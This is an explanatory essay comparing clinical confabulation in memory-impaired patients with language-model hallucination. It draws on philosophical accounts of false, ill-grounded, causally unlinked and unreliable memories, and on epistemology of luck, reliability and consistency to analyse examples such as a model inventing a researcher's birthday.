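# Confabulation in language models: how it is defined and measured when a false answer differs from an unreliable one

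## What confabulation is, in patients and in language models

Confabulation is asserting something as fact without a reliable basis. Doctors have long used the word for what happens when patients with damaged memories sincerely report things that never happened. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models sometimes give a fluent, specific and wrong answer when they should have said "I don't know". Most AI researchers call this "hallucination", usually meaning a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Authors disagree about whether an answer has to be false to count as confabulation.

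Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

The three false answers all differ, which suggests that the model had no date to repeat and made one up on each attempt. If it had picked up a wrong date from a careless web page, one would expect it to repeat that date. If the model was making dates up, its mistake was to answer at all. Had Kalai been born on 15 June, the second answer would have been correct, but the model would have arrived at it in the same way as the other two. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) puts the chance of a blind guess at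 a birthday being correct at 1 in 365.

Invented answers can also include a lot of convincing detail. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. None of the titles was right, and the real year was 2001.

### Confabulation in patients

A patient who confabulates produces a false memory and believes it, with no intention to deceive. The memory can be as small as a birthday. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, gives "honest lying" as a common description, a phrase that Scientific American's *Is Your Brain Lying to You?* credits to the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch. Doctors report confabulation most often in Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder that follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. It also occurs with Alzheimer's disease,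 brain injuries and aneurysms, and sometimes in healthy people.

In *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti describes a typical patient, Henry, who has frontal brain damage. Henry correctly says that he is married with four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he says four months, when the true figure is 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which they aren't. Henry has no reliable memories to draw on here, so he offers what seems plausible given what he does know.

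Clinicians distinguish provoked from spontaneous confabulation. A provoked confabulation is a response to a question. StatPearls gives the example of a patient who names the wrong person as the forty-fourth US president when he could have said "I don't know". A spontaneous confabulation occurs without a prompt, and may happen during dinner, for example. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a florid spontaneous case in a 61-year-old man, "C", who was in a London hospital in the early 2000s. C thought the year was 1976 and that the hospital was his normal accommodation. He said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, although his brother was visiting every week. Much of what C said had once been true. For example, he claimed to have worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but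 he had done that job 30 years earlier.

Kopelman's test battery included questions to which the expected reply is "I don't know". C confabulated five times on the questions about events in his own life, while healthy controls averaged two. He confabulated once on the general knowledge questions, where the controls also averaged two. So healthy people sometimes confabulate too, at least when tested.

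In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) concluded from a study of 16 patients with severe amnesia that spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate disorders. They counted a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if the patient had acted on a confabulation at least once. A 58-year-old woman, for example, packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed she had to feed her little boy, although all her children were adults. The researchers measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words that patients produced when recalling a word list. This woman produced none, while other patients produced dozens but never acted on a false memory.

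They also tested the popular idea that confabulating patients are filling gaps in memory. Of the 30 questions they asked, 15 were about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2 of these on average, compared with 1.1 for the other amnesic patients and 0.8 for healthy controls. The differences were not statistically significant, and nine of the 15 patients who took the test answered none of the fake questions. The groups were small enough that a real effect could have gone undetected, and a few patients did answer many of the fake questions. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the claim that chatbots invent things to fill gaps "just as patients do".

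### Why some writers prefer the word to "hallucination"

A hallucination is a false perception, such as seeing or hearing something that isn't there. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that the term doesn't fit language models because they have no sensory experience. They say a model is making something up, which psychiatry calls confabulation, but they concede that "hallucination" is more familiar and evocative. Vannacci (2026) raises the same objection about perception in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to a medical journal. Benning (2023), in *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors*, adds that using "hallucination" loosely stigmatises people who have real hallucinations.

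The borrowed word "confabulation" has its own problems, since "honest lying" implies a speaker who believes what he says. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, prefer it for chatbots but place the likeness mainly in observable behaviour. The models they describe have no memory of a lived past and no awareness that could fail. They think "hallucination" fits one kind of AI error fairly well, in which speech-recognition software transcribes words nobody spoke, often from silence or background noise. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for chatbot errors too, but note that the human experience is quite different. The dispute over names is connected to a larger one over definitions, but the birthday example needs explaining under any name.

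### How a language model arrives at an answer

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model processes a huge body of writing and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nobody labels the statements in that writing as true or false, as OpenAI points out, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Later training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, but it still works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Together, these probabilities determine the probability of every possible continuation.

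The software usually writes an answer one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it explains why the same question can get different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Its instructions are identical each time, so the difference comes from the random draw.

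If the model had put 90% of its probability on a single date, three independent birthday answers would all differ less than 3% of the time, because at least two of them would have to miss that date. If it had spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, they would all differ more than 99% of the time. The model's three different answers fit the even spread over 365 dates far better, but they also fit a spread over far fewer dates. With six equally likely dates, three answers would still all differ more than half the time.

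Developers can also reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which controls how varied the draws are. At the lowest temperature, the model returns its most likely continuation every time. DeepSeek-V3 might then have given the same wrong birthday on all three attempts, with no better basis for it.

Language models invent birthdays but hardly ever misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text and birthdays follow none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that even a model trained on error-free text may make up a date to complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" if the text never mentioned that birthday. For a simplified setting, they prove that the hallucination rate on such patternless facts after pretraining has a rough lower bound,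 equal to the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times. The bound describes a model fresh from pretraining, and later training can teach it to withhold answers.

### Abstention and calibration

In this literature, abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. A question with one right answer can end in a correct answer, an error or an abstention. The birthday prompt came close to asking for an abstention but didn't get one. Kalai and colleagues also got no abstentions when they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion. Claude's was "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit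 the letters.

A count of correct answers doesn't distinguish a model that abstains from one that invents an answer. *The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 conference paper, reports on 200 answers to trivia questions from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, its accuracy rose to 17%, but it attempted every question and confabulated on 66%.

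The same paper sorts the model's fabrications into "spontaneous" and "provoked" ones, chiefly by how confident and elaborate they are. These clinical labels fit awkwardly, because every answer was a reply to a question and so was provoked in the plain clinical sense. Schnider and colleagues deliberately left severity and elaborateness out of their definitions, and found that patients who confabulated spontaneously did not produce more provoked errors than the other patients.

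Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers given with that confidence are correct. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, when a calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence, about ninety are right. One answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, because calibration is a property of a set of answers.

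Calibration is also different from accuracy. A model with no information about someone's birthday could reply "15 June, but there is only a 1-in-365 chance that I'm right". If it did this for every such birthday, its calibration would be excellent even though its answers would be nearly useless. OpenAI argues that calibration can even be easier for a weaker model. A small model that has learned no Māori can say so when it gets a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Well-calibrated confidence gives a model, or the people who run it, a sensible basis for deciding when to abstain.

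### Four cases

An answer can be true or false, and the process that produced it can be reliable or unreliable. A process is reliable if it gives true answers in a high share of the relevant cases. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations, and clocks provide an everyday example of each.

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable process** | A working clock shows the right time. A model names the capital of France, which its training text mentions constantly. | A well-kept clock is an hour slow on the morning summer time begins. A model repeats a wrong birthday from a normally accurate source. |
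| **Unreliable process** | Someone reads a stopped clock at the one minute when it is right. A model guesses a birthday and hits the date. | Someone reads the stopped clock at any other minute. A model gives three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. |

A true answer from an unreliable process is a lucky answer, and patients can give these too. If Henry had happened to say "30 years", he would have been right about his marriage, but his memory of it would have been no better. Bortolotti notes that someone without access to the relevant evidence may still say something true "by accident". Philosophers of memory disagree about whether to call that confabulation, and so do AI researchers.

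A normally reliable model that has absorbed a mistake from its training text may give the same wrong answer across different wordings and contexts. This is a false belief, in a purely behavioural sense of "belief". De Boer and colleagues call such a model misinformed and don't count its error as a confabulation. But a consistent answer doesn't guarantee a reliable process. A model may repeat one wrong date because it learned that date somewhere, or because one guess is slightly more likely than the others and the temperature is low.

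## Three accounts of confabulation in the philosophy of memory

Philosophers of memory have argued since about 2016 over what makes an apparent memory a confabulation. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, distinguishes three accounts: a confabulation is a false memory, an ill-grounded memory, or a memory that lacks the right causal history. Bernecker defends the third. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, defines confabulation as the product of an unreliable memory process. Bernecker treats this as a version of the ill-grounded account. Michaelian disagrees, and his reply to Bernecker's objections depends on the two accounts being distinct.

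### Confabulation as false memory

Doctors have usually included falsity in the definition of confabulation. Bernecker quotes five definitions from the clinical literature, all of which require the patient's report to be false or incorrect. Four add that the patient doesn't realise this or doesn't mean to deceive.

Suppose a patient with severe amnesia has no memory of yesterday's meals. A nurse asks what he had for lunch yesterday, and he sincerely says "tomato soup" because soup is the sort of thing hospitals serve. The kitchen makes tomato soup one day in ten, and yesterday was one of those days. Philosophers call this a veridical confabulation because it happens to be true. They call the usual false kind falsidical.

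If the patient says "tomato soup" every day and is right one day in ten, a definition that requires falsity implies that he confabulates only on the other nine. This is odd, because he arrives at the answer in the same way each time. Michaelian compares such cases with hallucination. Someone who hallucinates a cat isn't seeing one, even if a cat happens to be there.

Robins (2018), in *Mnemonic Confabulation*, thinks there may never have been a real veridical confabulation, meaning one that happens to be true, but holds that a definition shouldn't rule out something that could happen. Her example is an elaborate story that exactly matches a forgotten party, which is unlikely. Short answers are more likely to be true by chance, and an amnesic patient who guesses what they had for lunch on enough days will get some of them right.

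Bernecker has two further objections to defining confabulation by falsity. First, some confabulations are partly true. A mother may rightly recall that she has children but not that they have grown up and left home. Second, genuine memories can be partly wrong, and some psychologists hold that all of them are, so a false detail doesn't show that someone is confabulating. Michaelian grants that the false-memory definition may be good enough for most clinical purposes, since confabulations are usually false.

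### Confabulation as an ill-grounded claim

The philosopher William Hirstein dropped the requirement of falsity in his book *Brain Fiction* (2005). His definition, which Bernecker quotes in full, has six conditions. A person, Jan, confabulates if and only if:

1. Jan claims that something is so.
2. Jan believes it.
3. Jan's thought is ill-grounded.
4. Jan doesn't know that the thought is ill-grounded.
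5. Jan should know that it is ill-grounded.
6. Jan is confident of it.

The soup patient meets all six conditions. He sincerely and confidently claims that he had soup, but his only basis is what hospitals tend to serve, and he doesn't notice this. Hirstein explains the fifth condition by saying that someone whose brain was working properly would notice and wouldn't make the claim. None of the conditions concerns whether the claim is true. Robins quotes Hirstein as saying that a patient who gets a question right after six wrong answers "has not miraculously stopped confabulating".

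Bernecker objects to several of the conditions and considers the fourth too weak. If Jan suspects that her thought is ill-grounded but has no good reason for the suspicion, she doesn't *know* it, so she still counts as confabulating. Bernecker would instead require that she not believe her thought is ill-grounded.

The fifth condition is too strong, because people can only be expected to know what they are able to find out. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers chose among identical pairs of tights and tended to pick the one on the far right. When asked why, they praised its knit or its sheerness. Bernecker considers these explanations confabulated, but the shoppers had no access to the real cause of their choice, so it makes little sense to say they should have known better. Bernecker also notes that Hirstein knew the six conditions don't fit every case.

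The tights example doesn't involve memory, but Hirstein wanted one definition for everything called confabulation, including the stories some paralysed patients tell to explain why they aren't moving an arm. Robins thinks this is a mistake, because those cases are mostly attempts to explain one's own behaviour, and a false memory needn't explain anything. She even calls confabulated memories well-grounded, since seeming to remember an event gives a person at least some reason to think it happened. Hirstein's stricter notion of good grounds includes a high probability that the thought is true, so he and Robins contradict each other less directly than it sounds.

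### Confabulation as a missing link to the past

The causal account goes back to a 1966 paper by the philosophers Martin and Deutscher about what remembering is. In their example, a man called Kent has a car accident, and a second accident wipes out his memory of the first. A hypnotist then gives him the belief that he was once in a car accident, and the details happen to match those of the first accident. Kent's belief is true, but he doesn't remember the accident, because his experience of it played no part in producing the belief. On the causal theory, remembering requires a causal connection from the experience to the present memory, normally through a trace the experience left.

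Robins (2016) came to confabulation from a different kind of error, misremembering. In a standard psychology experiment, people study a list of related words that includes "juice". Later they correctly say that "juice" was on the list and "radio" wasn't, but many also "recognise" "fruit", which was never there. They do so about as often as they recognise words that were on the list, and warning them beforehand doesn't remove the effect. Their answer is wrong, but nobody would make this mistake without having retained something of the list.

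In a confabulation, by contrast, nothing from the supposed event is at work. Robins at first also required a confabulation to be false, which left no room for the lucky soup answer. She has since called this a mistake. Robins's revised account has three conditions for remembering, which she illustrates with a man, Jamari, who seems to remember opening a watch at his graduation party:

- The party must have taken place.
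- Jamari's picture of it must be accurate.
- A trace that the party left in his memory must have produced that picture.

If Jamari remembers the party but pictures a fountain pen instead of the watch, he is misremembering. If he forgot the watch, saw it again on a video and now mistakes what he saw there for a memory, he has relearned it. If his picture has no connection with any such party, whether or not there was one, he is confabulating. Baysan (2018), in *Memory, Confabulation, and Epistemic Failure*, objects that a state can fail Robins's conditions without being a confabulation.

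Bernecker holds that remembering requires not only a trace but also that a different experience would have led to a correspondingly different memory. Jane, for example, is depressed and convinced that nobody likes her, so she later remembers friendly people as unfriendly. She meets Jennifer, who really does dislike her, and afterwards she seems to remember Jennifer's dislike. Her memory is true, and the meeting helped to cause it, but she would have had the same memory if Jennifer had seemed friendly. Bernecker concludes that Jane doesn't remember Jennifer's dislike. The soup patient fails the same test, since he would have said "tomato soup" after a lunch of fish.

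### Confabulation as the product of an unreliable process

Michaelian rejects the causal theory altogether. He regards remembering as a kind of imagining, done by the same mental system that lets people picture next week's holiday. Since nobody has experienced next week, that system must be able to build a picture of an event without a trace of it. It often uses traces to build pictures of the past, but Michaelian thinks it needn't. He distinguishes remembering from confabulating by whether the process is reliable. He treats reliability as a tendency under normal conditions, so even a reliable process can produce several false results in a row.

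*Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* describes a typical clinical case, a patient known as SD who had suffered a severe head injury. When asked what he had done the day before, SD said he had won a running race and that his prize was a piece of meat, placed on his right knee. SD had been a runner and had once hurt his right knee in a race. His memory was combining pieces of different events in a way unlikely to produce a true account of the previous day.

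SD's answer contained real fragments of his past, which points to a difficulty for the causal account. Michaelian imagines Smith, a patient with a damaged memory who retains only the fact that he talked to his wife yesterday and invents the topic and the place. A trace of the day helped produce Smith's answer, but he is hardly remembering his day, even if the invented details turn out to be right. A causal theorist who looks only for a trace will have trouble explaining why Smith's answer is a confabulation and the "fruit" error isn't.

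Michaelian's 2016 classification uses three conditions: the accuracy of the result, the reliability of the process, and internality, which requires that the person contribute some of the content instead of merely repeating an outside source such as a diary. The table applies these conditions to the example of yesterday's lunch.

| Case | Internal | Reliable | Accurate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
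| Successful remembering | Yes | Yes | Yes | A healthy person recalls the soup she ate. |
| Misremembering | Yes | Yes | No | She also "recalls" the bread that usually comes with it, but there was none yesterday. |
| Veridical confabulation | Yes | No | Yes | The amnesic patient invents soup, and it was soup. |
| Falsidical confabulation | Yes | No | No | He invents soup, and it was fish. |
| Veridical relearning | No | Yes or no | Yes | Someone who has forgotten the meal reads "soup" in his diary and takes himself to remember it. |
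| Falsidical relearning | No | Yes or no | No | The same happens, but the diary is wrong. |

Relearning may be reliable or unreliable, depending on how accurate the diary is and how carefully its owner uses it. Michaelian added internality because two conditions yield only four combinations, too few for six cases. A causal theorist who asks only whether the person retained information and whether the result is accurate cannot distinguish the lucky soup answer from the correct diary entry, since both are accurate and neither involves retention.

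Misremembering has a slightly different meaning in this scheme. Robins treats it as a distortion of something retained, while Michaelian treats it as a false result from a reliable process, though he accepts that the "fruit" error depends on something retained from the list.

### Bernecker's objections

Bernecker argues that poor grounds can't distinguish confabulation from memory, because some memories have poor grounds and some confabulations have good ones.

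A memory can lose its justification without becoming a confabulation. Jill, for example, learned long ago that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. As a practical joke, her friends tell her that it happened in 1964 and show her convincing fake evidence. Jill still believes and remembers that it was 1963, but she can no longer rule out 1964, so her belief is no longer justified.

Bernecker's example of the opposite case is boundary extension. People who have looked at a photograph often remember a little more of the scene than it showed. The addition is usually right, because the mind bases it on what such scenes are normally like. Bernecker calls the result a confabulation because the person never saw that part of the scene. But if the process is reliable, the memory is justified under reliabilism, roughly the theory that reliably produced beliefs are justified. Bernecker adds that some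 philosophers consider a belief justified when it fits well with a person's other beliefs, and that a confabulation can meet this standard too. For example, the soup patient's answer fits everything he knows about hospitals.

These are serious problems for a definition like Hirstein's, which depends on the word "ill-grounded". It is less clear whether they affect Michaelian's. The example of boundary extension is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Bernecker's paper, which earlier lists it among the ways a properly working memory preserves truth, and puts confabulation on a separate list of processes that don't.

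### Michaelian's reply

In *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining*, Michaelian (2018) answers that his account is about reliability, not justification. A coffee machine is reliable if it tends to make drinkable coffee, whether or not anyone ought to drink it. Similarly, a memory process is reliable if it tends to give accurate results, whether or not a person ought to believe them. Michaelian can therefore agree that Jill's belief is unjustified and still say that she remembers, because nothing has gone wrong with the process. The argument about beliefs that fit together fails against him for the same reason, since a good fit with other beliefs doesn't make a process reliable.

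Michaelian denies that boundary extension is confabulation. It happens to healthy people all the time, and a definition that included it would count much of ordinary memory as confabulation. He also denies that a memory has to match the original experience. People often remember an event as an onlooker would have seen it, including themselves. They never had that view, but Michaelian sees no reason to call such memories defective.

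Bernecker pointed out that relearning something isn't a mistake, and that any mistake lies in taking the relearned fact for a memory of the experience. In response, Michaelian accepts that a causal theorist could drop relearning from the list of memory errors and make room for veridical confabulation. The causal classification would then contain the same four cases as his own first classification: remembering, misremembering and the two kinds of confabulation. He concedes that it isn't obvious how to choose between the two classifications.

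Thinking about that mistake led Michaelian to add a second level to his account. People also monitor the apparent memories they produce, accepting some and rejecting others. He cites a patient of Schnider's, Mrs B, who confused the day and the place and spoke of obligations she no longer had, all with complete conviction. Her monitoring failed to reject the faulty apparent memories she was producing.

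Memory and the monitoring of memory can each be reliable or unreliable, and each can be right or wrong in a particular case, which gives 16 combinations. Michaelian sorts these into four groups by whether each ability is reliable. Both are reliable in healthy people, and both are unreliable in patients like Mrs B. In the third group only memory is unreliable, and in the fourth only monitoring is.

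In this scheme, monitoring has to determine whether the process was reliable. It cannot directly check whether the memory is true. Suppose the soup patient thinks "tomato soup", senses that he is only guessing, and says that he doesn't know. Michaelian counts this as a correct judgement, even though tomato soup was the right answer. He likewise thinks that a healthy person who accepts the memory of the missing bread judges correctly and is merely unlucky. He calls misremembering "epistemically innocent" because the flexible memory that produces it also lets people imagine the future.

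Michaelian treats failed monitoring as characteristic of confabulation but doesn't require it. On his view, a patient who usually recognizes invented memories as invented is still confabulating, in a milder form. Hirstein's definition excludes the inventions that the patient recognizes, because it applies only to what someone believes and claims.

### Cases and words

Robins, Bernecker and Michaelian now agree that the lucky soup answer is a confabulation. Several of their remaining disputes are largely about words. Bernecker and Michaelian give the same description of someone who relearns a fact from a diary, but disagree about whether to classify it as a memory error. They also agree on what happens in boundary extension. Whether to call it "confabulation" is partly a matter of usage, but the question also involves a substantive disagreement about whether a memory has to match the original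 experience.

The causal theorists and Michaelian disagree about some cases. Suppose the hospital serves tomato soup every day. The patient has no memory trace of yesterday's lunch, but he knows the menu and uses it to build a vivid picture of himself eating soup. Bernecker would call this a confabulation, because the patient would have pictured soup even if the kitchen had served fish. Michaelian allows general knowledge to make a memory reliable when the event has left no trace, so he could count this as remembering. His verdict depends on how broadly he describes the process, since picturing lunches from a fixed menu is very reliable but picturing yesterday from general knowledge may not be.

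Michaelian and Robins disagree in the opposite direction about Smith, who retained only the fact that he had talked to his wife. Michaelian calls his answer a confabulation, while on Robins's account the trace seems to make it misremembering. Michaelian admits that real cases of either kind may be hard to identify.

Michaelian claims that his account is easier to test in practice. A doctor can ask a patient about many lunches and count the errors, but nobody can go back and change what the patient ate to see whether the answer changes. Bernecker had argued that neither account is easier to test, because both depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Michaelian is right that a long record of errors is good evidence of an unreliable process. But he also holds that a damaged memory sometimes works reliably, so a patient who has been wrong about nine lunches might really remember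 the tenth. The record is therefore weaker evidence about any single answer.

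## Why a correct answer reached by luck is judged differently

Suppose someone believes, for no good reason, that the universe contains an even number of stars, and happens to be right. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) gives this as an example of a true belief that isn't knowledge. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, because the belief is true only by accident. A model that guesses a birthday and hits the right date is lucky in the same way, and so is the amnesic patient who correctly says he had tomato soup.

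### Luck despite good evidence

One traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief. The belief about the stars doesn't meet this definition because nothing justifies it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that a belief can meet the definition and still be true by luck.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know this. His conclusion is true and he has good evidence for it, but it isn't knowledge, because the coins that make it true are his own, which he has never counted.

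A model asked for a chemist's birthday could end up in Smith's position. It might search the web, open a reputable page about another chemist of the same name, and report the date given there. If both chemists were born on 15 June, the answer comes from a good source but is correct only by coincidence.

### Reliability and safety

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a theory of justification now called process reliabilism. In its simplest form, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Perception and memory usually produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman left the required success rate vague, but it must be well above 50% and can be less than 100%.

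A reliabilist therefore considers a blind guess at a birthday unjustified even when it happens to be right. For the same reason, a false answer can be justified if it comes from a process that is usually right.

Reliabilism about justification doesn't explain why Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's case. Counting coins is a reliable process, and so, presumably, is believing a company president about who will get a job. Many philosophers therefore think that knowledge also requires a condition that excludes luck. One candidate is safety, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard. A belief is safe if it is true in all the closest possible cases in which the person forms it by the same method. Smith's belief isn't safe, because he could easily have put one more coin in his pocket, and then he would have held the same belief and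 been wrong.

Read literally, Beddor's wording of the safety condition can count a lucky guess as safe. Suppose a model guesses "15 June" as the birthday of someone born on that day, but would have given a different date with a different random draw. Beddor's wording considers only close cases in which the model gives the *same* answer, and the person was born on 15 June in nearly all of them. An obvious fix is to consider every answer the method would give to the question in close cases. The guess is then unsafe, because almost every other draw gives a false date, while "Paris" is still safe as the answer for the capital of France.

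An older condition, Robert Nozick's sensitivity, concerns what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. Sensitivity and safety can give different results for the patient whose hospital serves tomato soup every day. If the kitchen never changes the menu, his belief that he had soup is safe, but it isn't sensitive, because he would have believed the same thing if he had eaten fish. Bernecker's reason for calling this patient's answer a confabulation is close to sensitivity, while Michaelian's emphasis on reliability is closer to safety.

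### What reliability adds to an answer that is already true

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If two cups of espresso taste equally good, one is no worse for having come from a machine that usually makes bad coffee. Similarly, if two answers are both true, one seems no better for having come from a reliable source. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp any value that reliability could add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* presents it as a difficulty for theories that define knowledge as reliably formed true belief.

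Goldman and Erik Olsson reply that a reliable source makes further true beliefs more likely. Suppose two models both give the right birthday for a composer, but one is right for 90% of composers and the other for 5%. The two answers are equally true, but someone who then asks about a second composer is much more likely to get a correct answer from the first model.

Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, objects that this reply depends on future regularities that might not hold. If the better model's owner deletes it right after the first answer, its reliability won't produce any more true beliefs. But if knowing something is always better than being right by luck, its extra value shouldn't depend on whether anyone asks another question. This is a good objection to the reply as a general theory of why knowledge is valuable, but it matters less to someone choosing a model, who usually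 has more questions to ask.

Reliability also matters when people can't check an answer. The swamping problem concerns two answers already known to be true, but someone who asks a model for a birthday usually doesn't know the date. Until she finds out, she can only judge the answer by its source. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, points out that people get most of their beliefs this way. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the engineering, and the engineers used equations that other people had established. People therefore have a reason to treat a lucky source differently from a reliable one before they know which answers are true, even though reliability doesn't make a true answer any truer.

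### Which process produced the answer?

Judging whether a process is reliable requires first specifying the process. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman illustrate this difficulty, known as the generality problem, with a woman named Smith who looks out of her window and comes to believe there is a maple tree near her house. The process she used could be described as perception, vision, vision in good light, or vision on a Tuesday afternoon. All of these descriptions are correct, but the processes they describe may have different success rates.

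Whether a language model's correct answer counts as reliable can depend on how we describe what the model was doing. Suppose a model that never abstains takes a test of 1,000 questions, 837 about capital cities and 163 about the birthdays of obscure people. It gets 95% of the capitals and 3% of the birthdays right, for about 800 correct answers, or 80% overall. One of those correct answers is the birthday of a little-known chemist.

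| Description of the process | Share correct | Verdict on the chemist's birthday |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network answering questions | 80% | Probably reliable |
| The network answering questions about obscure birthdays | 3% | Lucky |
| The network answering this exact question at the lowest temperature | 100% | Perfectly reliable |

The model's overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions in the test. If half the questions had been about capitals and half about birthdays, the model would have scored 49%. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to any particular answer.

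The 3% figure is better, but it may still combine two different processes, recall and guessing. The model gets about 30 of 1,000 obscure birthdays right, while blind guessing would get only about three (0.3%). If the model recalls the dates it has learned and guesses blindly at the rest, about 27 of its 30 correct answers come from recall, and it would be wrong to call those lucky.

The narrowest description is useless because it would count every correct answer, including the three lucky guesses, as coming from a perfectly reliable process. At the lowest temperature, the model always gives the same answer to a question, so its success rate on that question is either 100% or 0%.

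James Beebe proposed finding the right level by starting with a broad class of cases and dividing it only as long as the divisions change the success rate. In the example, this would separate capitals from birthdays, and then learned birthdays from guessed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Julien Dutant and Olsson that this procedure either doesn't always pick out one process or makes reliability the same thing as truth. The example shows the danger, since separating the three lucky hits from the other guesses also changes the success rate.

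Jack Lyons instead describes a process by its information-processing steps and the conditions that affect them, such as lighting and attention in vision. Šekrst (2024), in *Chinese Chat Room*, suggests treating language models similarly, with settings such as temperature as part of the description. The description could naturally also include how well a model has learned a fact, which affects accuracy much as light affects vision. This would distinguish the 27 learned birthdays from the three guesses without counting every correct answer as reliable. The drawback is that a user can't see what the model has learned.

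Goldman doubts that one has to identify a single correct description. In his example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it in detail. Similarly, users can see that a model is good at capitals and bad at the birthdays of obscure people. That gives them enough reason to distrust a birthday they haven't checked, but not enough to say whether a particular correct one was lucky.

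### Consistency on one question

Answers can be consistent without being reliable, like those of a stopped clock. Reliability depends on how often answers are true across a class of questions, so repeating a single question can't measure it.

In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) compared consistency with correctness. They chose 128 people from Wikipedia's lists of people from Portland (Oregon), France, Japan and Ethiopia, and asked several models for each person's birth date, wording the question in 32 slightly different ways. They set the temperature at or near zero so that differences between the answers came from the wording, not from random sampling.

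GPT-4, the best of these models, was right 54.4% of the time overall. When all 32 of its answers about a person agreed, it was right 90.8% of the time. Falcon-7B, a much weaker model, gave 32 identical answers for 20 of the people but was right about only one of them.

Jacomy and Borra conclude that perfect consistency is enough, for practical purposes, to rule out epistemic luck. For example, they say GPT-4 knew Steve Jobs's birth date, which it gave correctly for all 32 wordings of the prompt. Their Falcon results count against this conclusion. Falcon's one correct date was just as consistent, but its 19 consistent errors suggest that the correct answer was lucky. Consistency was good evidence of a reliable process in GPT-4 because its consistent answers were usually right, and the only way to learn that is to check many of them.

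A model can also be reliable on a class of questions but unreliable on one question in it. The imaginary model gets 95% of capitals right, but for one country it might give two cities about equally often. If it names the correct city, its good record on other capitals doesn't make that answer much less lucky.

### Is everything a model says confabulated?

Some writers think the distinction between lucky and reliable answers doesn't apply to language models. In a 2024 blog post, the software company Scott Logic argues that models produce true and false statements the same way, by choosing plausible next words. It objects to both "hallucination" and "confabulation" because they suggest an abnormal event with its own cause. It prefers "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech that is indifferent to the truth. If confabulation means giving an answer without a reliable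 basis, then by the same argument, models seem to confabulate all the time.

But one mechanism can be reliable for some inputs and unreliable for others, just as the same eyes see well in daylight and poorly in the dark. The imaginary model uses one network for every question, yet it gets 95% of capitals right and only 3% of obscure birthdays. A reliabilist can accept Scott Logic's whole account of the mechanism and still say that only the guessed birthdays are confabulations.

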